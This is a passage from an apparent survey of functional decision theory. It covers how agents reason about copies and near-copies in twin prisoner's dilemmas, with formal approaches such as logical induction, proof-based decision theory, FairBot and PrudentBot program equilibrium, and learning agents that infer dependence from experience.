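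But even a weak link can be enough to favor taking one box. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box for every Scot if most Scots take one box. The readers change the outcome only if non-readers who take one box make up between 40% and 50% of all Scots. If the agent thinks this figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 90%, she gives the readers a one in nine chance of changing the outcome. Taking one box then gains her about $111,000 on average and costs her $1,000.

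This calculation assumes that readers learned an argument from the tale and go through it when they choose. If the tale only made them fond of boxes, that fondness would be like the shared temperament that overrides the function in both twins, and wouldn't connect their choices to hers.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a stricter view. Even if Scots take one box because they share a decision procedure, the predictor may respond to which procedure they have and ignore what it recommends. The paper concludes that a Scot should then take both boxes and get the million as well. This is correct if the predictor always fills the box for Scots. But if the predictor keeps learning from what Scots do, and they all reason this way, it will soon stop filling their boxes.

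### Near-copies

Soares and Levinstein claimed that a functional agent can cooperate with a twin who runs a close approximation of her algorithm. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that they didn't explain why an approximation would be enough. Real agents can't carry out the ideal calculation, so they estimate expected utilities from random samples or use rules of thumb, and they rarely take exactly the same shortcuts. Each therefore computes its own function, in effect a table that lists an act for every situation. If two tables differ in even one entry, they are different functions and appear as separate variables in the agent's graph. When she varies her own function, her twin's act stays the same, so she defects.

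Kollin prefers a version of the theory that uses conditional probability instead of an intervention. The agent considers what her twin's function probably returns, given that hers returns "cooperate". Suppose she thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. Each twin follows the ideal recommendation with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They then act alike with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², and the gap between the evidential agent's two probabilities, *q* − *r*, is (2*a* − 1)².

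| Accuracy, *a* | *q* | *r* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent who uses conditional probability cooperates when *a* is above about 0.516, because the gap then exceeds 0.001. An agent who intervenes only on her own approximation defects even if both approximations are 99% accurate.

A functional theorist could reply that both twins get simple problems right, so for those problems they compute the same function. Kollin answers that the twins would then have to draw the line between simple and difficult problems in the same place. This seems too strict, because their functions only need to give the same output for the problem they face, and a disagreement about some other problem shouldn't affect that.

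A commenter thought that Kollin took the rules for these graphs too seriously. People add functions to a model of the world because the functions help them predict what follows from a decision, and agents who care about different things may reasonably add different ones. This lets an agent represent herself and a near-copy with one variable. But it also means that two agents who disagree about whether they depend on a common function can't settle the disagreement by looking for the correct graph.

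Another suggestion is to treat near-copies as cases where the agent is uncertain whether two functions are identical. This makes sense when she hasn't compared the programs. But suppose she knows that her copy's function differs from hers on exactly one input in a thousand, but doesn't know which one. She is then certain that the functions are different, yet almost certain that her copy will act as she does.

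The share of inputs on which two functions agree doesn't measure dependence either. Suppose the agent's function returns "cooperate" on 999 of 1,000 inputs. A program that always returns "cooperate" agrees with her function on 99.9% of inputs, but it would still cooperate if her function returned "defect". The foreign calculator never displays the same thing as the ordinary one, although both displays depend on the same sum. Differences in code are also a poor measure, since two chess engines with no code in common might always choose the same move.

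A good measure would have to reflect how much the copy's function changes when the agent supposes a change in her own. But that is the dependence she wanted to find out in the first place. Because of this circularity, functional decision theory doesn't yet assign a degree of dependence to near-copies. The same problem arises for two agents who both follow the theory perfectly but have different goals and knowledge, because their decisions are outputs for different inputs.

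### Causal agents who pass as copies

An agent can also be wrong about whether her partner is a copy. This can happen in a population where most people are functional agents, a small share *e* are causal agents, and nobody can tell them apart. They meet in random pairs and play the twin dilemma once. The functional agents cooperate because their partners probably reason as they do, and the causal agents defect.

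- A functional agent can expect $1,000,000 × (1 − *e*).
- A causal agent can expect $1,000,000 × (1 − *e*) + $1,000.

If 5% of the population are causal agents, they average $951,000 and the functional agents average $950,000. The causal agents average $1,000 more whatever their share, although everyone would get only $1,000 if everyone reasoned as they do. This makes it harder to argue that a causal agent would want to become a functional one, since in this population he would lose money by converting.

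Defenders of the functional theory can reply that an agent always benefits from being mistaken for a copy, just as a cheater benefits when nobody checks. The advantage might not require a different decision theory. Suppose everyone is a functional agent, but 99% play in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. Someone in a red room might reason that her choice is tied mainly to the choices of the few others in red rooms. If they all defect and the people in blue rooms cooperate, the people in red rooms do better, as the causal agents did.

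But if the agents choose a policy before they learn the colour of their rooms, they do better by cooperating in both. Everyone then gets $1,000,000, compared with an average of $990,010 if those in red rooms defect. Functional agents also lose their advantage over causal agents when they are the minority, because the causal majority defects against everyone.

### The same function from unrelated origins

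Two agents may also compute one function although they share neither code nor ancestry. For example, species on distant planets might evolve brains with different circuits that handle the prisoner's dilemma in exactly the same way. If the agent knows that her function and her partner's are the same, but hasn't worked out what it returns, the four views treat the partner as follows:

| View | The partner with unrelated internals |
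|---|---|
| Functional | Both acts depend on one function, so the agent cooperates |
| Evidential | Her act is evidence about her partner's, so she cooperates |
| Causal | Her act has no effect on her partner's, so she defects |
| Abstraction-based | The internals are independent, so two separate boxes are valid |

Soares and Levinstein hold that systems computing the same function produce identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", so it doesn't matter how the two species came to compute it. The same is true on the pragmatic version, since two thermostats from rival firms can count as equivalent without sharing any circuitry.

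Demski's remark about the Scots raises the possibility that matching outputs aren't enough unless there is a reason they match. We can apply this idea to convergence, which he doesn't discuss, by comparing two tables that each list "cooperate" or "defect" for the same 1,000 inputs. Someone filled in one table by running the agent's program on each input, and someone else filled in the other by tossing coins. By luck, every entry matches.

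Both tables give the same output as the agent's program for every input, so by the usual definition both compute her function. But if her program had returned something else, the table made from it would have been different, while the table made from coin flips would have been the same. If dependence requires a reason for the match, only the table made from her program depends on her function. The two tables could still be physically identical, so they differ in their history, not in their present function or machinery.

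An agent is very unlikely to meet the table filled in by coin tosses. If she has checked 980 entries and all of them match, the other 20 would all match by chance only about one time in a million. So in practice, good evidence that a system computes her function is also good evidence that there is a reason why it does.

But she couldn't distinguish the tables by playing against them. Demski suggests that a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might more easily infer that it controls the other player than discover that the two run on separate computers. It would see the same matching moves against either table if both players received the same inputs.

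Suppose a reliable informant tells an agent that her partner is the table from the coin tosses and that it matches her function completely. An evidential agent who hasn't yet worked out her own choice will cooperate. So will a functional agent who uses Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. A functional agent who requires a reason for the match will defect, as a causal agent would.

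## Formal methods for working out how copies' choices depend on each other

Functional theorists want an agent's act and her copy's act to change together when she considers hypothetical choices, but they have no agreed rule for near-copies or differently written programs. Several formal methods are attempts to supply one. Each uses information about the two systems, such as a graph, their source code or a record of their past acts, to connect the copy's act to the agent's.

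### Supposing that a function returns something else

A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function returns "cooperate", then "if it returned 'defect', her twin would defect" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Standard logic makes every such conditional true, including "if it returned 'defect', her twin would cooperate". Probability theory has a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate enough model of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act the agent won't perform. A probability conditional on such an act is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

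In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks that if one mathematical truth failed, either all of mathematics would be radically different or every statement would be true. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he pictures a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value in either case. An agent can't decide whether to cooperate by comparing worlds like that.

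Functional theorists want her to suppose that both calculators' displays change but physics doesn't. She also has to limit which arithmetical consequences she draws. If she supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7226, she can subtract 1048 from both sides and get 6288 = 6178, so she has to stop before that step. Nobody has a general rule for which consequences to draw and which to ignore.

Demski's partial answer relies on logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which each statement's probability is its price, between 0 and 1, and the prices change as the method has more time to compute. The prices must prevent any betting strategy that a computer could run in reasonable time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited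 amount. For example, the distant digits of π seem to have no pattern. If the method kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.5 for one distant digit after another, someone could profit by betting against these statements. The price has to settle near 0.1 until there is time to calculate the digit.

An agent with probabilities like these can be unsure what her function returns while she is still working it out. She can then give "My function returns 'defect'" a probability above zero and calculate what is likely given that it is true. Her beliefs about atoms needn't change, because nothing she has calculated so far connects them with her function's output. MacAskill also cites an argument that no probability function could represent such suppositions, because any probability function must assign probability 1 to every logical truth. That argument applies only to reasoners who have already drawn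 every logical consequence of what they know.

The answer is partial for two reasons. Once the agent finishes the calculation, the probability that her function returns something else is again at or near zero. Until then, she is using conditional probabilities, as an evidential agent does. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could bring back the problems of evidential decision theory, such as an agent taking the smaller sum because taking the larger would suggest that a cosmic ray had struck her.

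### Graphs with a node for the function

The functional formula avoids conditional probabilities by intervening on a node for the agent's function, but it doesn't include a method for constructing the graph.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The graph they want has two arrows into the opponent's act, one from the agent's function and one from a random variable that determines whether the opponent matches or reverses it. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, cooperating is then worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. But a procedure that searched for exact copies of the agent's function would miss this opponent and leave out the first arrow, so defecting would look $1,000 better than cooperating.

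Even finding the exact copies is difficult. An accurate model of the world would describe molecules, and someone would have to work out which of them run which algorithm. A copy's program might also be written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled.

A graph with a single node for the function also leaves out the physical process that computes it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that might overheat because some acts take more computation than others. They raise this as a problem for causal graphs with a single node for the agent's act, but it applies equally to a node for the function. If the node carries no information about the transistors, the graph may leave out the heat, even though the heat affects the payoff. They think a graph could probably represent such a problem, but it isn't obvious how.

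MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli's *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses causal graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second node for its mechanism, the rule that determines the variable's value from its causes. The mechanism for an agent's act is her decision rule, and the mechanism for her twin's act is his. The modeller can then link the twins by connecting their decision rules without connecting their acts. If the agent intervenes on her act, her twin's act stays the same, but if she intervenes on her rule, his rule changes too. One graph can therefore represent both the causal and the functional calculation.

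The modeller still has to decide whether the two rules depend on each other, and experiments don't settle this for copies. Suppose an engineer installs one program on two machines from the same disk. Rewriting the program on the disk before installation changes both machines, but rewriting it on one machine afterwards doesn't change the other. These results establish what causes what, and a causal theorist already accepts them. A functional theorist wants the two rules to change together even after installation, and no experiment on the machines shows that they do.

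### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a method that needs no graph, which they call proof-based updateless decision theory. It takes as input the agent's source code and a program for her environment, which includes her twin and calculates her payoff. It also needs a list of the policies available to her and a list of possible payoffs, from best to worst. It then searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. In the twin dilemma, the search goes like this:

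1. The best payoff is $1,001,000. The method looks for a proof that if the agent's program returns "cooperate", she gets this amount, and then for a similar proof about "defect". It finds neither, because her twin runs the same program and the two acts match.
2. The next payoff is $1,000,000. There is a proof that if her program returns "cooperate", she gets this amount, so the method returns "cooperate".

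The method does not require a specification of where the copies are, because any proof about the payoff must already take account of everything in the environment that depends on the agent's program. For the same reason, the copies can work differently inside. Alpha and Beta, the two programs that compare the same options in a different order, have different code, but if the axioms are strong enough to prove that both return the same act, the method treats them as it would treat exact copies. If the programs always agree but no proof of this exists, the method does not detect the connection. It therefore works at the level of the function, but only as far as facts about the function can be proved from the code.

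No computer can carry out the method in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they intend the method to define the best policy, not to be run. A more serious limit is that the method looks for proofs of definite payoffs. Against the opponent who matches the agent only 80% of the time, neither act guarantees a particular payoff, so the search finds no proof. The method then returns whichever policy comes first alphabetically, which here is "cooperate".

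The method can also find proofs that are valid but useless. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and her program is a single instruction to return Low. The method can prove from the axioms that the program doesn't return Med. It can therefore also prove "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3", since a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. It may then name Med as her best policy, although High pays more. These proofs are often called spurious because they rely on the act being impossible rather than on its effects.

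An agent who uses the method to make her own choices doesn't have this problem. Suppose the axioms proved that she won't defect. They would then also prove that if she defects, she gets $1,001,000, the best payoff on the list, so the method would return "defect". This contradicts the original proof, so consistent axioms can't rule out any of her options in advance. But this holds only when the search itself makes the choice. An engineer who uses the method to evaluate a simpler program, such as one that always returns Low, can still get a wrong answer. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex something must be before it makes sense to ask what it should have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

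A game from Vladimir Slepnev shows a different weakness in the proof search. A person and a program that can simulate him each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows only that the program is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to adapt. The program simulates him, finds that he writes 9, and writes 1. He chose 9 because of what he knew about programs of this kind, so his choice depended on how the program reasons. But he never worked out the program's output, so the proof search treats his 9 as fixed.

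### Programs that read each other

In program games like those Cooper and colleagues study, each player's program chooses its action by checking a condition, such as whether the other program's text matches its own, instead of by considering a hypothetical about the copy. A pair of programs is in "program equilibrium" if neither player would do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma, and the agent's program may meet any of four partners:

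- an exact copy of itself
- a copy with a comment added, which the computer ignores when it runs the program
- a program that follows the same rule but is in another programming language
- a sabotaged copy, which differs in a single character and as a result always defects

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so it cooperates with the exact copy and none of the others. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of the copy with a comment.

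Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because each needs a proof about the other. One might expect both searches to fail, in which case both would defect. Barasz and colleagues prove that they cooperate:

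1. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and *B* the statement that the second does.
2. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true. Likewise, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
3. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional from the two programs' code.
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever such a system proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*", it also proves *S*. It therefore proves "*A* and *B*".
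5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The result depends on which act requires a proof. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its partner will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other. This happens even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot, since it cooperates when it finds no proof.

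Since the argument depends only on what the programs do, FairBot also cooperates with the copy with a comment and with the version in another language. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they search for proofs in different axiom systems, as long as both systems include everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument. A version that checks only proofs up to some maximum length also cooperates with itself if the maximum is large enough. FairBot finds no proof that the sabotaged copy will cooperate, so it defects against that copy.

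If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as an example of program equilibrium. A player who replaces her FairBot with another program can't get the $1,001,000 for defecting against a cooperator, so she can't improve on the $1,000,000 she already gets.

Programs can cooperate in this way even when they compute different functions. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect and earn $1,000 more. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator, so its function differs from FairBot's, but it cooperates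 with FairBot and with itself.

For the second proof, PrudentBot uses FairBot's axioms plus the statement that they are consistent, because FairBot's axioms alone are too weak. FairBot defects against the constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To predict this, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists, which implies that FairBot's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

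Neither program compares the payoffs of its own two acts, so neither has to consider what would happen if its function returned a different output. The designer made that comparison when choosing which program to submit. This avoids counterpossibles, but it leaves open what an agent already running some program should suppose when she considers defecting. The proof-based programs also fail to cooperate with partners whose behaviour nobody can prove anything about, even if those partners would cooperate.

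Oesterheld and several colleagues studied an approach that doesn't require programs to read each other's code. Each program receives only a single number measuring how different the two programs are, and it might cooperate if the number is below some threshold. The researchers prove that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the source code.

In a simple version, each player chooses only a threshold. Each program receives the gap between the two thresholds plus a separate random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. If both players choose 1, both programs always cooperate. Now suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9, hoping her program will occasionally defect.

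- The gap is now 0.1, so her program defects whenever the error is above 0.8. This happens 20% of the time and earns her an extra $200 on average.
- Her partner's program sees the same gap and defects whenever its error is above 0.9. This happens 10% of the time and costs her $100,000 on average.

Any other reduction also loses her far more than it gains, and raising the threshold only makes her partner defect more often. Cooperation is therefore stable even though the programs never have exact information about each other.

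The choice of measure determines which level of description matters. In the table, one version measures differences in the programs' text, and the other measures differences in what the programs would do given each possible number.

| Partner | Exact text | Proof | Difference in text | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
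| Copy with a comment | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Same rule, other language | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Sabotaged copy | Both defect | Both defect | Only the agent cooperates | Both defect |

The textual measure produces the worst error in the table. The sabotaged copy differs by only one character, so the agent cooperates with it and gets nothing. The behavioural measure gives the right answer for all four partners, but calculating it requires knowing how each program would act.

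### Learning the dependence from experience

An agent who has no graph, source code or measure of difference may still be able to learn how her partner's acts correlate with her own. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of agents who do this. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a complete "universe" that specifies both how she acts and how everything else responds, so she has to predict her own acts as well as her observations. In the most general version of the theory, universes are programs, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities.

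A conventional learner changes her beliefs about her environment only when she observes something. This agent also treats her own acts as evidence about which universe she is in. For each possible act, she works out how likely each universe is given that she takes it, then chooses the act with the highest expected reward. This is evidential decision theory applied to a series of decisions. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in this setting.

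The main example with copies is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players care only about the current round. They are exact copies but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy. If the other is not a copy, she assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently at random from the same pool as her own.

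As with the machines that might share a routine, her act is evidence about her partner's act, with a strength equal to her current probability that her partner is a copy. She gains 2 if her partner cooperates and 1 if she herself defects, so she cooperates once this probability is above one half.

Since the players really are copies, they make the same choice in every round, and each match makes it more likely that they are copies. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the partner is a copy is

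α / (α + (1 − α) × *m*)

Suppose α is 30%, half of the pool would defect in the first round, and a quarter would defect in both of the first two. Each player's probability that the other is a copy rises from 30% to 46% after one round of defection and 63% after two, so the players defect twice and then cooperate in every later round. But if 60% of the pool would defect forever against a partner who keeps defecting, the probability never rises above 42%, and the copies never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that cooperation eventually begins if α is greater than *m* / (1 + *m*), where *m* is now the probability that a policy from the pool would defect forever against such a partner. Otherwise both players always defect.

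In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the correlation weakens as the agent becomes surer of what she will do. It doesn't weaken here, because if she defected after a long run of cooperation, she would conclude that her policy was to cooperate for that long and then defect, and a copy would have the same policy.

The general theorems of Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives some probability to the universe she is actually in (a "grain of truth") and to every possible sequence of acts and observations (a "grain of uncertainty"). The first assumption is hard to satisfy because the actual universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on her hypotheses. If she adds her policy to the list of hypotheses, her best policy may change, and the new one may not be on the list. The paper also constructs a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can reason about universes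 containing agents who use the same predictor.

Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions about what will actually happen become accurate over time. In repeated games where the players see all of each other's acts, they come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each player does what is best by her own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. This doesn't guarantee that copies cooperate, since the copies who always defect are also in such an equilibrium.

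Counterpossibles return once both players are certain to cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so the theory needs another way to work out what would follow from it. Meulemans and colleagues give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε, then let ε shrink towards zero. For every ε above zero, the partner is certain to defect if the agent does. Meulemans and colleagues keep this conditional probability in the limit, so the agent cooperates.

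But one could equally give probability ε to the outcome in which only the agent defects. Cooperation again becomes certain as ε goes to zero, but now she expects her partner to cooperate even if she defects, so she should defect. If nobody ever defects, the players can't learn from experience which version is right. For this reason, the paper also defines an "embedded equilibrium", in which all players evaluate acts that are never taken using one externally supplied distribution. The distribution might represent genetic kinship, or a designer's requirement that the players use the same policy. Whoever supplies it has to decide how the players' choices depend on each other, as a modeller does when drawing the arrows in a graph.

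Untested beliefs are a bigger problem outside these simple games, when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. An agent might believe that any departure from her current policy would be disastrous, and so never find out that she is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in this general setting, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs.

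In this framework, a policy is a mapping from past events to the probabilities of acts, so two programs that compute the same mapping count as the same policy even if their code differs. Meulemans and colleagues measure functional similarity by how much information an agent's policy provides about her environment, including the other agents in it. Suppose every policy in the pool either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. If an agent's partner has a one-half chance of being her copy and is otherwise drawn independently from the pool, their policies match 75% of the time, and each policy provides about 0.19 bits of information about the other. If the partner is certain to be a copy, each policy provides one bit.

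Code matters because it affects the starting probabilities. A program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once, so it is roughly half as long as a program for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues argue that starting probabilities that favor short programs therefore support a large α. They also prove that, with such starting probabilities, the agent's policy always provides some information about her environment.

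The argument for a large α is weaker than it looks because two agents can differ in many more ways than they can match. Suppose every agent is a 10-bit program, giving 1,024 possible agents. For a given agent, the universe in which her partner is a copy has weight 1/1,024, and each universe with a different partner has weight 1/1,048,576. But there are 1,023 universes with a different partner, and together they weigh almost as much as the one with the copy. This makes α about one half, which is still enough for eventual cooperation in the repeated game unless the whole pool would defect forever. If the instruction to use the same program twice took five more bits, α would fall to about 3%, and the copies would cooperate only if less than about 3% of the pool would defect forever.
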